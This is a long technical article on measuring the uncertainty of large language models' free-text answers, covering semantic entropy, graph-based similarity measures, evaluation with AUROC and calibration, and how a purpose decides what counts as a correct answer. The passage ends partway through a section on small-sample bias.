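# Uncertainty and ground truth for open-ended language model outputs

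## What is a language model uncertain about when it writes free text?

A large language model is a neural network that responds to a prompt by continuing the text. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write code, and the wrong responses often read as smoothly as the right ones. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to score how unsure a model is about each output, so that a person or a program can accept the output, check it or discard it. Many of its methods were developed for tasks with a fixed list of possible outputs, such as sorting photographs into categories. Free text has no such list, which changes what the score can mean.

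### From tokens to a distribution over responses

A model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation until the procedure picks a marker that ends the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

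$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model gives the four tokens of "The capital is Paris" probabilities of 0.1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. If the model then stops with probability 1, the response has a probability of about 0.10. This is low only because the model rarely starts with "The", and after "The capital is" it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99.

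The predictive distribution gives the probability of every possible response to a prompt. It is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Researchers therefore estimate it by running the same prompt several times, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A small sample can miss some responses, and one with a probability of 5 per cent is absent from ten samples about 60 per cent of the time.

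Uncertainty also depends on the sampler's settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw, and Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that changing it amounts to using a different language model. An uncertainty score therefore applies to a model with particular settings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimated uncertainty from ten samples at temperature 1, with the least likely tokens cut off, but judged accuracy on a separate response drawn at temperature 0.1, which came from a sharper distribution than the one their score described.

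Researchers cannot always see a model's token probabilities. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not expose them, so *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) could test those models only with measures that use sampled text or the model's stated confidence.

Where the probabilities are available, length gets in the way. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.12 as a whole; one of 100 such tokens has 0.00003. Many measures therefore use a length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

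$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

This gives 0.9 in both cases. But it also raises "The capital is Paris" from 0.10 to 0.56, above a one-token "Paris" at 0.5, and the normalised values of all responses no longer add up to one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) noted in *Semantic Uncertainty* that length normalisation had worked in experiments but had little theoretical justification. Using it amounts to assuming that long responses are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

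### Entropy over strings

The usual way to turn a distribution into a single score is Shannon entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits and gives one photograph probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its entropy is $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or about 0.94. The maximum for three classes is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. (Logarithms to base 2 give the same quantity in bits, here 1.36.)

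The figure is informative because the classes exclude one another, so a photograph of a cat is not also a photograph of a rabbit. Strings of text need not exclude one another, as Kuhn and colleagues showed using answers about the capital of France. The first two rows below are their example, and the third extends it. In every row the three strings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Possible responses | Entropy over strings | Entropy over answers |
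|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "Rome", "London" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" | 0.94 | 0 |

Entropy over strings is the same for a model that divides its answers among three cities and for one that always names Paris in varying words. The right-hand column shows semantic entropy, which is computed after adding up the probabilities of strings that give the same answer. This measure distinguishes the three cases, but someone must first decide which strings give the same answer.

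### What the score might be about

The question "What is the capital of Bolivia?" has two plausible answers, since Sucre is the constitutional capital and La Paz is the seat of government. A model may give "Sucre" and "La" similar probabilities as the first token. If it writes "La", the next token is almost certainly "Paz", so an uncertainty score taken from that step alone is close to zero. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) warn that token-based measures can mislead in this way, because once an early token is wrong, everything after it can look highly probable.

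Samples that vary between "La Paz" and "It's La Paz" differ only in wording, while "La Paz" and "Sucre" differ in meaning. Whether the answer is true is a separate question, because a model that had learned an error in training could answer "Santa Cruz" in every sample, with no entropy over strings or meanings. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not detect such consistent mistakes. A model can also be uncertain about which answer the user wants. The same prompt could come from a pupil studying the constitution, who needs "Sucre", or from a visitor looking for a ministry, who probably needs "La Paz".

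Much of this variation comes from the human writing that models learn from. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) describes three things a person does when responding to a prompt: interpreting it, deciding what to convey, and putting that into words. Each can vary. "The fish is ready to eat" can mean that the food is ready or that the fish is hungry. Two people who understand the question "Should we have guns at home?" in the same way may still give opposite answers, and two who agree may word their answers differently. The amount of variation also depends on the task. The source text largely determines what a translator should convey, whereas a storyteller can continue from an opening line in almost any direction.

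A statement that a model is uncertain is therefore incomplete on its own. Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state which parts of the process they vary (the phrasing of the prompt, the sampling, the person or model that interprets the response) and which property they care about (exact wording, meaning, style or correctness). If a model sometimes answers "Edinburgh" and sometimes "Edinborough", an analyst who treats the two as the same answer will call it certain, while one who counts exact strings will not.

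### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which more information would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which it would. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data would settle exactly. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini gave that digit as 6, but it is 5, and a model with better knowledge would have no uncertainty about it.

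There is a standard formula for the split, which treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as themselves unknown:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models that fit the training data, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the mutual information between response and parameters, measures how much those models disagree, and represents epistemic uncertainty. If one of two equally plausible models always answers "Paris" and the other always answers "Rome", each has zero entropy, so the total of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, is all epistemic. If both models give each answer half the time, the total is the same but all aleatoric.

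For large language models this is mostly theory. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that these models have too many parameters for anyone to work out which other values would have fitted the data. Kuhn and colleagues sampled from a single model and did not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues did the same.

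Baan and colleagues also objected to the division in principle, arguing that it conflates whether uncertainty comes from the data or the model with whether anyone can reduce it. Textbooks would classify the variation in people's responses to a prompt as irreducible noise in the data, yet clearer instructions to the people writing the responses can reduce it. Similarly, asking the user a question might resolve an ambiguous prompt, even though further training won't reveal what the user meant.

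Goloburda and colleagues tested how much the cause of uncertainty matters in practice. They wrote 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one without the context needed to answer it. The causes call for different reactions, because a model that lacks knowledge should look the answer up or decline to answer, a model with several good answers can give any of them without a warning, and a model that lacks context should ask for it. The team ran 16 uncertainty measures on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4.1. Averaged over these models, every measure became worse at identifying bad responses when either of the other two causes was present alongside missing knowledge. A smaller trial on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 suggested the same, so the problem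 does not appear to be limited to older models.

### How researchers check a score

Three ideas come up whenever researchers test an uncertainty measure, and five invented responses can illustrate all three. Confidence here means the opposite of uncertainty.

| Response | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.3 | no |

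Selective prediction means accepting a response only when its uncertainty is low enough. Accepting all five responses gives an accuracy of 60 per cent. A confidence threshold of 0.7 keeps only A and B, which raises accuracy to 100 per cent but leaves three prompts unanswered, including one the model had got right.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score ranks responses across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The three correct and two incorrect responses make six pairs, and the correct response has the higher confidence in every pair except D against C. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, length-normalised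 entropy over strings did moderately better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.69 averaged over five question-answering datasets and six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often responses are correct, so about 80 per cent of responses with a confidence near 0.8 should be correct. Five responses are too few for a proper test, though their average confidence of 0.6 matches the three out of five that are correct. Good ranking does not imply good calibration, or the reverse. Dividing every confidence in the table by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but lowers the average confidence to 0.06, far below the share correct. Setting every confidence to 0.6 makes the average match again but lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Liang and colleagues remark that papers often report ranking results as calibration.

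### No agreed outcomes, and often no single correct one

All three checks require the last column of the table, and entropy requires a list of possible outcomes. Both are in doubt for open-ended text. Baan and colleagues described these two problems in 2023.

To express uncertainty, we first have to lay out the alternatives, or possible worlds. A die roll has six, if we ignore the chance that the die lands on its edge. Nobody can list all the valid sentences for a system that writes answers in English, so modellers use the set of all token strings, most of which no one would ever write. Grouping the strings by meaning gives a more sensible set of outcomes, but there is no agreed way to draw the groups. Merging "La Paz" and "the seat of government, La Paz" may suit one reader but lose a distinction that another needs.

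The other gap is in the ground truth, meaning whatever a response is compared with to decide whether it is correct. Evaluations commonly compare one probable response with one reference answer from a dataset. Annotators could have written many other answers to an open-ended prompt, and Baan and colleagues insist that a lack of variety in a dataset shows only that the data are sparse. These evaluations therefore count an adequate response as an error if it differs from the reference, and they penalize an uncertainty measure for rightly giving that response high confidence.

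Researchers also cannot bypass the labels and check the uncertainty directly. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictive state and say that it has no ground truth of its own, so no measurement shows how unsure a model should have been. Researchers can only test whether high uncertainty goes with incorrect responses. *Position* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that if the judge marking open-ended responses is unreliable, any verdict on the uncertainty measure is also suspect.

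## Why can the same answer be right for one purpose and wrong for another?

Free text has no built-in list of possible answers or standard of correctness, but a purpose can supply both. If we know what someone will do with an answer, we can work out which differences between responses matter to them, and treat responses as the same answer if they differ only in ways that don't.

Suppose someone asks a model when the Berlin Wall fell. The correct date is 9 November 1989. In ten samples, the model answers "9 November 1989" four times, "November 1989" three times, "1989" twice and "1990" once. The person asking might be an archivist who needs the exact date to caption a photograph, a student who needs only the year for a timeline, or someone who wants to know whether the Wall fell before the Soviet Union dissolved, which happened in December 1991.

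| What the person needs | Meaning classes and their probabilities | Entropy | Responses that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact date | four: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.85 bits | 4 of 10 |
| The year | two: 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 9 of 10 |
| Whether it was before the Soviet Union dissolved | one: 1.0 | 0 bits | 10 of 10 |

The model, the prompt and the samples are the same in every row. The answer "1989" is correct for the student but useless to the archivist. The false answer "1990" still leads the third person to the right conclusion.

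Of the four classes in the top row, only "1990" conflicts with the others. "November 1989", for example, is compatible with "9 November 1989". Most of the 1.85 bits comes from variation in how much detail the model gives. The archivist still has reason to count this variation, because a single run of the model has a 60% chance of not giving the exact date.

### How a purpose sorts answers into classes

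In linguistics, Van Rooy (2003) argued in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* that people ask questions to choose between actions. He described the asker's situation by the actions available, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and how good each action would be in each state. An answer resolves this decision problem if the same action is at least as good as all the others in every state the answer leaves open.

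The asker's purpose determines how precise an answer has to be. If you ask where I live because you have one plan for a person in Amsterdam and another for a person in Utrecht, "In Amsterdam" is enough. If you were coming to visit, you would need my address. Van Rooy also repeats an example from earlier linguists in which a traveller called Jill is asked whether she knows where she is and answers "Helsinki". That answer shows that she knows where she is if she is stepping off a plane, but suggests that she is lost if she is stepping out of a taxi.

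People adjust to such differences without being told to. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) asked 91 people in a shopping centre in Lille for the time. Some people heard only the question, while others also saw the asker hold out a watch and say that it was going wrong. The researchers estimated how many people rounded by comparing the share of answers that were multiples of five minutes with the 20 per cent expected by chance. About 94 per cent rounded after the plain request, but only 49 per cent did when the asker mentioned the faulty watch. Laziness cannot fully explain the rounding, because in another of their experiments 57 per cent of people with digital watches rounded, although reading out the display would have been easier.

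In *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*, Potts (2012) found the same pattern in an online game where two players search a maze for playing cards without seeing each other's position. He studied 849 answers to the question "Where are you?", whether asked or implied. Players who were dividing up the board said things like "upper left", whereas players who needed to meet or find a particular card gave much more specific locations. The people in both studies could usually guess what the answer was for, but a model often has to answer without knowing the purpose.

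To compute an entropy, we also need a purpose that sorts answers into separate classes. In *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, Liu (2025) notes that users can define "the same answer" to suit their needs, as long as the definition meets three conditions. Every answer must be the same as itself. If A is the same as B, then B must be the same as A. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. "Gives the same year" meets all three. "Gives a year no more than one year away" fails the last, because it matches 1988 with 1989 and 1989 with 1990, but not 1988 with 1990. So a person who can tolerate small errors may have a clear purpose that still doesn't sort answers into separate classes.

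Sorting answers into classes also fails when more than one answer would do. In another of van Rooy's examples, someone wants an Italian newspaper, which may be on sale at the station, at the palace or at both. If both sell it, a model that names each place half the time has an entropy of 1 bit over places, although every response serves the asker. But we cannot put the two answers in one class, because if only the station sells the paper, the answer "the palace" sends the asker to the wrong place. We need a score for how useful each answer would be in each situation, which is one reason some researchers define uncertainty as an expected loss.

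### Why ignoring distinctions never raises entropy

In the Berlin Wall example, entropy fell each time the person needed less detail. This always happens when the classes for one purpose are made by merging the classes for another.

Call the detailed classes fine and the merged ones coarse, so that each fine class $f$ lies inside exactly one coarse class $c$. The probability of a fine class is the probability of its coarse class multiplied by its share of that class, $p(f) = p(c)\,p(f \mid c)$. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the entropy over fine classes, $H(F)$, splits into two parts:

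$$H(F) = -\sum_c \sum_{f \in c} p(c)\,p(f \mid c)\,\big[\log p(c) + \log p(f \mid c)\big]$$

Within each coarse class the shares add up to one, so the part containing $\log p(c)$ reduces to the entropy over coarse classes, $H(C)$. The rest is the average entropy inside the coarse classes:

$$H(F) = H(C) + \sum_c p(c)\,H(F \mid C = c)$$

Entropy is never negative, so neither is this average, and $H(C)$ cannot exceed $H(F)$. The two are equal only if the merging never joins two answers that the model actually gives.

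For the Berlin Wall, the coarse class "1989" has a probability of 0.9. It contains three fine classes with shares of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, whose entropy is 1.53 bits. The class "1990" contains only one fine class, so it adds no further entropy. The archivist's entropy is therefore the student's 0.47 bits plus 0.9 × 1.53, or 1.85 bits.

Merging classes has the opposite effect on accuracy. It can only increase the number of responses that suffice, because a response with the right day also has the right year. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 in December 2023 for the birth date of a man named Mark Bils. Its responses included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, all of which are wrong dates in the right year. If we treat these as three equally likely answers, the entropy is 1.58 bits over dates and zero over years.

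In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) measured how common this is, using the birth and death dates of prominent people. Ministral 3 3B, a small open-weight model, answered correctly 38 per cent of the time. When they cut its more detailed answers back to the year, accuracy rose to 75 per cent. More than half of the answers they had marked as wrong therefore contained the right year.

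But anyone can reach high accuracy and low entropy by ignoring enough distinctions. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, a paper from 2000, notes that George Washington was born in Virginia, in the United States and on Earth, but that only "Virginia" is much use as an answer. When Ellinger and Groh reduced the dates given by an even smaller model, LFM2.5-1.2B, to the century, its accuracy rose from 14 to 87 per cent. These century-level answers averaged only 0.03 on a scale that gives 1 for a correct day, about 0.54 for a correct year and about 0.18 for a correct century, and subtracts 1 for an error.

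A scale of this kind also reflects a particular purpose. It gives the exact date of the Berlin Wall's fall almost twice as much value as the year alone. That may suit a general reader, but the student with the timeline gains nothing from the extra detail. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their scale does not account for how the value of information changes with context.

### When purposes do not nest

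The entropy rule applies when one set of classes is a merged version of the other. Many purposes are not related in this way. Suppose we ask a model when and where each of two singers was born, and draw ten samples for each. (The singers and the numbers are invented.)

| Prompt | Sampled responses | Entropy over years | Entropy over places | Entropy over full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer A | "Leeds, 1931" 5 times, "Leeds, 1932" 3 times, "Leeds, 1933" twice | 1.49 bits | 0 bits | 1.49 bits |
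| Singer B | "Leeds, 1931" 6 times, "York, 1931" 4 times | 0 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |

Someone arranging the singers by age should worry about singer A, while someone mapping their birthplaces should worry about singer B. If both people accept only responses with an entropy below 0.5 bits, each will accept the response that the other rejects. Two responses can share a year but differ in place, or the reverse, so neither set of classes is a merged version of the other, and either entropy can be higher.

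The rule does apply to the last column, because full answers are finer than places, and each singer's entropy over places is no higher than the entropy over full answers. But singer A has higher entropy than singer B over full answers and lower entropy over places. The rule compares two sets of classes for the same prompt, so it does not guarantee that different prompts stay in the same order. Selective prediction depends on that order, so a system that ranks prompts by entropy over full answers can send the mapmaker to check the wrong singer.

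Van Rooy describes a similar result about the value of questions, which follows from a theorem the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If any answer to one question also settles another, the first, more detailed question is at least as useful for every decision. If neither question settles the other, each is more useful than the other for some decision, so which one is better depends on what the asker has to decide.

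### Where shared meaning is the wrong standard

Semantic entropy groups responses by a rule that does not suit every purpose. Kuhn and colleagues put two responses in the same class if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, give two cases in which this rule fails.

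Style transfer means rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its meaning. Suppose a user asks for a formal version of a message to a colleague, and the model answers "Could you please send me the file?" in half of the samples and "Send the file over, will you?" in the other half. Semantic entropy is zero because it measures only variation in meaning, but half of the responses fail the task because they aren't formal.

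The other is a question that the model answers consistently but supports with different facts each time. Asked whether Einstein was alive in 1950, it may respond "Yes, he died in 1955", "Yes, he turned 71 that year", or "Yes, he signed a manifesto against nuclear weapons in 1955". Each fact settles the question, and none entails the others. If five samples give five different facts, they form five classes with an entropy of 2.32 bits, the same as for five conflicting answers. Someone who only wants the yes or no faces no uncertainty, but a biographer collecting evidence might care a great deal about which facts appear.

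So meaning classes can be too coarse for one task and too fine for another. Wang and Holmes propose deriving uncertainty instead from a measure of how well a response would serve if some other response were the true one.

A less radical remedy is to change the comparison rule with the type of task. *SAGE* (2026), a method for getting models to state their uncertainty in words, compares multiple-choice answers by the option chosen, because a general measure of similarity might merge two options that exclude each other. It compares numbers after putting them in a standard form, mathematical expressions by whether they are equivalent, and free-text facts by known aliases or mutual entailment. This prevents some obvious mistakes, but the type of task does not determine the purpose. The archivist and the student ask the same free-text factual question, so they would get the same rule.

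Rules for marking accuracy also reflect a purpose, often one that nobody has discussed. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instructs its judge to allow a response that is more or less specific than the reference answer, provided it still answers the question correctly. Ellinger and Groh accept a date that is less specific than the reference but count a more specific one as an error, because they cannot verify the extra detail. If the reference answer is "1989", the response "9 November 1989" can be correct under the first rule but is incorrect under the second. If the reference is the full date, both rules allow "1989", which is specific enough for the student but not for the archivist.

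Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state which property they care about. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell who an accuracy or entropy figure is meant for.

### Claims that are true or false whatever the use

*Position*, by Chen and colleagues, makes an argument that seems to count against all this. It says that the view that open-ended text has no single ground truth confuses the many ways of expressing information with whether the information is correct. For example, lawyers can argue a case in many ways, but the precedent they cite is either real or invented. A treatment plan can vary in tone, but the prescribed dose is either safe or toxic. If this is right, a change of purpose should not make a correct answer incorrect.

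Whether a claim is true does not depend on who asks or why. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1990" is false for every purpose, and so is an answer that presents an invented court case as real. "This dose is safe" is an incomplete claim until we specify the patient, because the same amount can be safe for an adult and toxic for a child. Once we do, the claim is true or false for everyone.

A response made up of true claims can still be the wrong answer. A true statement about the adult dose of a medicine is irrelevant to a parent who asks how much to give a toddler. Saying that the dose is "a few hundred milligrams" is precise enough for a pharmacist who suspects a tenfold error in a prescription, but not for a nurse filling a syringe. One real precedent may be enough for a lawyer supporting a minor point, but a lawyer who has to know whether any court has ruled the other way needs a complete list.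 People ordinarily consider relevance, precision and completeness when they judge whether an answer is correct, and all three depend on what the answer will be used for.

A useful answer does not always have to be literally true. The person asking about the Soviet Union reached the right conclusion from "1990", and a stranger who is told "ten past three" at 3:08 will still be on time for a 3:30 appointment. Van der Henst and colleagues argue that the conclusions listeners are entitled to draw must be true, but not always the words themselves. The wrong year is riskier than the rounded time, though, because people expect times to be rounded but don't expect a year to be off by one, and the person who was told "1990" may repeat it to someone who needs the exact year. A developer who cannot control how people reuse a response therefore has good reason to count a false claim against the response,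 even when the claim did not harm the person who asked.

Even when we know whether each claim in a response is true, how uncertain the model is about the response as a whole depends on which differences we count. Suppose ten sampled treatment plans all name the same drug, split evenly between two doses, and vary in tone. The entropy is zero over drugs, 1 bit over doses, and higher still if we also count differences in tone. Chen and colleagues focus on the dose, which is surely right because people use treatment plans to treat patients. A linguist studying how models address patients would focus on the tone.

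For open-ended text, *Position* recommends splitting a response into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and checking each against outside sources. That would catch an invented precedent or a wrong dose, but not a plan that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, because every claim in the plan could be true. The person checking has to know what the plan is for to count the omission as an error.

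## How is uncertainty about meaning measured?

Researchers who measure uncertainty rarely know what each response is for, so they choose one comparison rule in advance and apply it to every prompt. Usually, the rule is that two responses are the same answer if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues built semantic entropy on this rule in 2023, and most later measures of uncertainty about meaning change one part of their method.

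### Semantic entropy step by step

The method samples several responses to a prompt, sorts them into meaning classes and computes the entropy over the classes.

To sort the responses, Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model, a smaller language model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Theirs was a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters. They put the question before each response because "Paris" alone states nothing. After "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other, so they belong in the same group.

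The program takes the responses one at a time. It compares each one with the first member of every existing class, checks entailment in both directions, and starts a new class if it finds no match. Suppose a model gives these five responses to "What is the capital of Australia?" (The probabilities are invented.)

| Response | Probability | Meaning class |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | Canberra |
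| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.05 | Sydney |

Sorting the five responses into classes takes five comparisons instead of the ten needed to check every pair, because a response that matches one member of a class should also match the others.

The probability of a class $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled responses in it, divided by the total for the whole sample. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these class probabilities:

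$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y_i \in c} p(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{i} p(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

The five probabilities add up to 0.80. The Canberra class accounts for 0.60 and the Sydney class for 0.20, so dividing by the total gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Semantic entropy is therefore $-(0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25)$, or 0.56. Entropy over the five strings would be 1.46, mostly because of differences in wording.

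For models that do not expose their probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a version that uses only the share of responses giving each answer. Three of the five responses name Canberra and two name Sydney, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67. As the number of samples grows, each share approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. In their experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

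The formula above is from 2024. The one printed in the 2023 paper takes the unweighted average of $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the classes. For two classes with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, it gives 0.84 instead of 0.56, because the rarer answer has as much weight as the common one.

### The first results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, which Meta released in 2022. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-normalised entropy over strings was slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.75.

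Counting the meaning classes among ten responses scored 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.9 classes for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right.

The researchers also checked the sorting by hand on 300 examples from each dataset. The entailment model was right about 93 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 95 per cent on CoQA. But when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, its accuracy on CoQA fell to 61 per cent, because many of the responses had become jumbles of words from the passage.

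Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They used LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (facts from Wikipedia), NQ-Open (Google searches), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (school arithmetic). The team withheld the passages that come with some of these questions, because models given them made too few mistakes to study. They also replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, whose entailment decisions agreed well with those of human raters.

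Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over strings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.70. A classifier trained on the model's internal states gave 0.69, and it did even worse on types of questions that were not in its training data.

Entropy over meanings beat entropy over strings by 0.10 in 2024 but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in 2023. One likely reason is that in 2024 Farquhar and colleagues asked for complete sentences, which can vary in wording much more than the short phrases that answer a trivia question.

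Longer texts need an extra step. One sampled biography may describe a person's family while another describes their career, so neither entails the other even if all their facts are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed semantic entropy over these and the original claim, and averaged the results across each claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

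### Degrees of similarity instead of classes

A response either belongs to a meaning class or does not, but some answers are partly alike. For example, a model asked which city Zeus was the patron god of might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) used this example in *Generating with Confidence* to argue for a measure of similarity that can take intermediate values.

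Their measure treats the $m$ sampled responses as points in a network. The strength of the link between responses $i$ and $j$, written $w_{ij}$, is the probability of entailment according to DeBERTa, averaged over the two directions. These strengths form a matrix $W$. A second matrix, $D$, has the sum of each row of $W$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From these they compute the normalised graph Laplacian $L$, its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, and the score:

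$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

When every link is either 0 or 1 and the responses fall into separate groups, $L$ has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group and its other eigenvalues are 1. Each group adds 1 to the score, so the score equals the number of meaning classes. Links between 0 and 1 give fractional scores. For two responses with similarity $a$ to each other and 1 to themselves, the formula reduces to $2/(1+a)$. The score is 2 if the responses are unrelated, 1 if they are identical, and 1.33 if their similarity is 0.5.

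Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from a similar network. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give the formulas for its most common form:

$$L = D - W, \qquad K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\operatorname{Tr}(e^{-tL})}, \qquad H = -\operatorname{Tr}(K \ln K)$$

The matrix $e^{-tL}$ describes how heat would spread through the network in time $t$, with more flowing along stronger links. Dividing by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) makes the eigenvalues of $K$ add up to one, as probabilities do. $H$ is the Shannon entropy of those eigenvalues. It is low when all the responses are closely linked, because one eigenvalue dominates, and highest when they are unrelated, because all the eigenvalues are equal.

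The measures give different numbers for the same samples. The table shows four simple cases with twenty responses each, calculated with $t = 0.3$, the value Hoche and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Twenty responses | Semantic entropy, by counting | Laplacian score | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Two groups of ten, with similarity 0.5 between the groups | 0 or 0.69 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
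| Two unrelated groups of ten | 0.69 | 2 | 1.99 |
| All unrelated | 3.00 | 20 | 3.00 |

In the second row, semantic entropy depends on whether the comparison rule merges the two groups. The other measures place this case between full agreement and a clean split. The measures also use different scales, and kernel language entropy is above zero even for twenty identical responses. These differences in scale do not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a threshold chosen for one measure cannot be reused for another.

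Lin and colleagues sampled twenty responses per question from OPT-13B, LLaMA-13B, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested each uncertainty measure by having a system refuse the questions it ranked as most uncertain, then averaging the accuracy on the rest over all rates of refusal. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, this average was 61 per cent when the system refused at random, 79 with semantic entropy and 85 with the Laplacian score. A perfect ranking would have given 87. With LLaMA 2 on the same dataset, semantic entropy gave 94 per cent and the Laplacian score 93.

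They also tried two other scores based on the same network, but the choice among the three mattered less than how they measured similarity. One method counted two responses as similar if they did not contradict each other. When a model was asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, its responses included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These do not contradict one another, so the model looked certain by this measure. Measuring similarity by entailment correctly showed that the responses had little in common.

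### Why a few samples undercount meanings

Ten responses can fall into at most ten classes, so the counting version of semantic entropy cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. It therefore underestimates the entropy of a model that divides its answers evenly among twenty meanings, which is $\ln 20$, or about 3.00.

Entropy estimates from small samples are also too low on average when there are few meanings. Suppose a model gives two answers with different meanings equally often, so that its true entropy is 0.69. Two samples will agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

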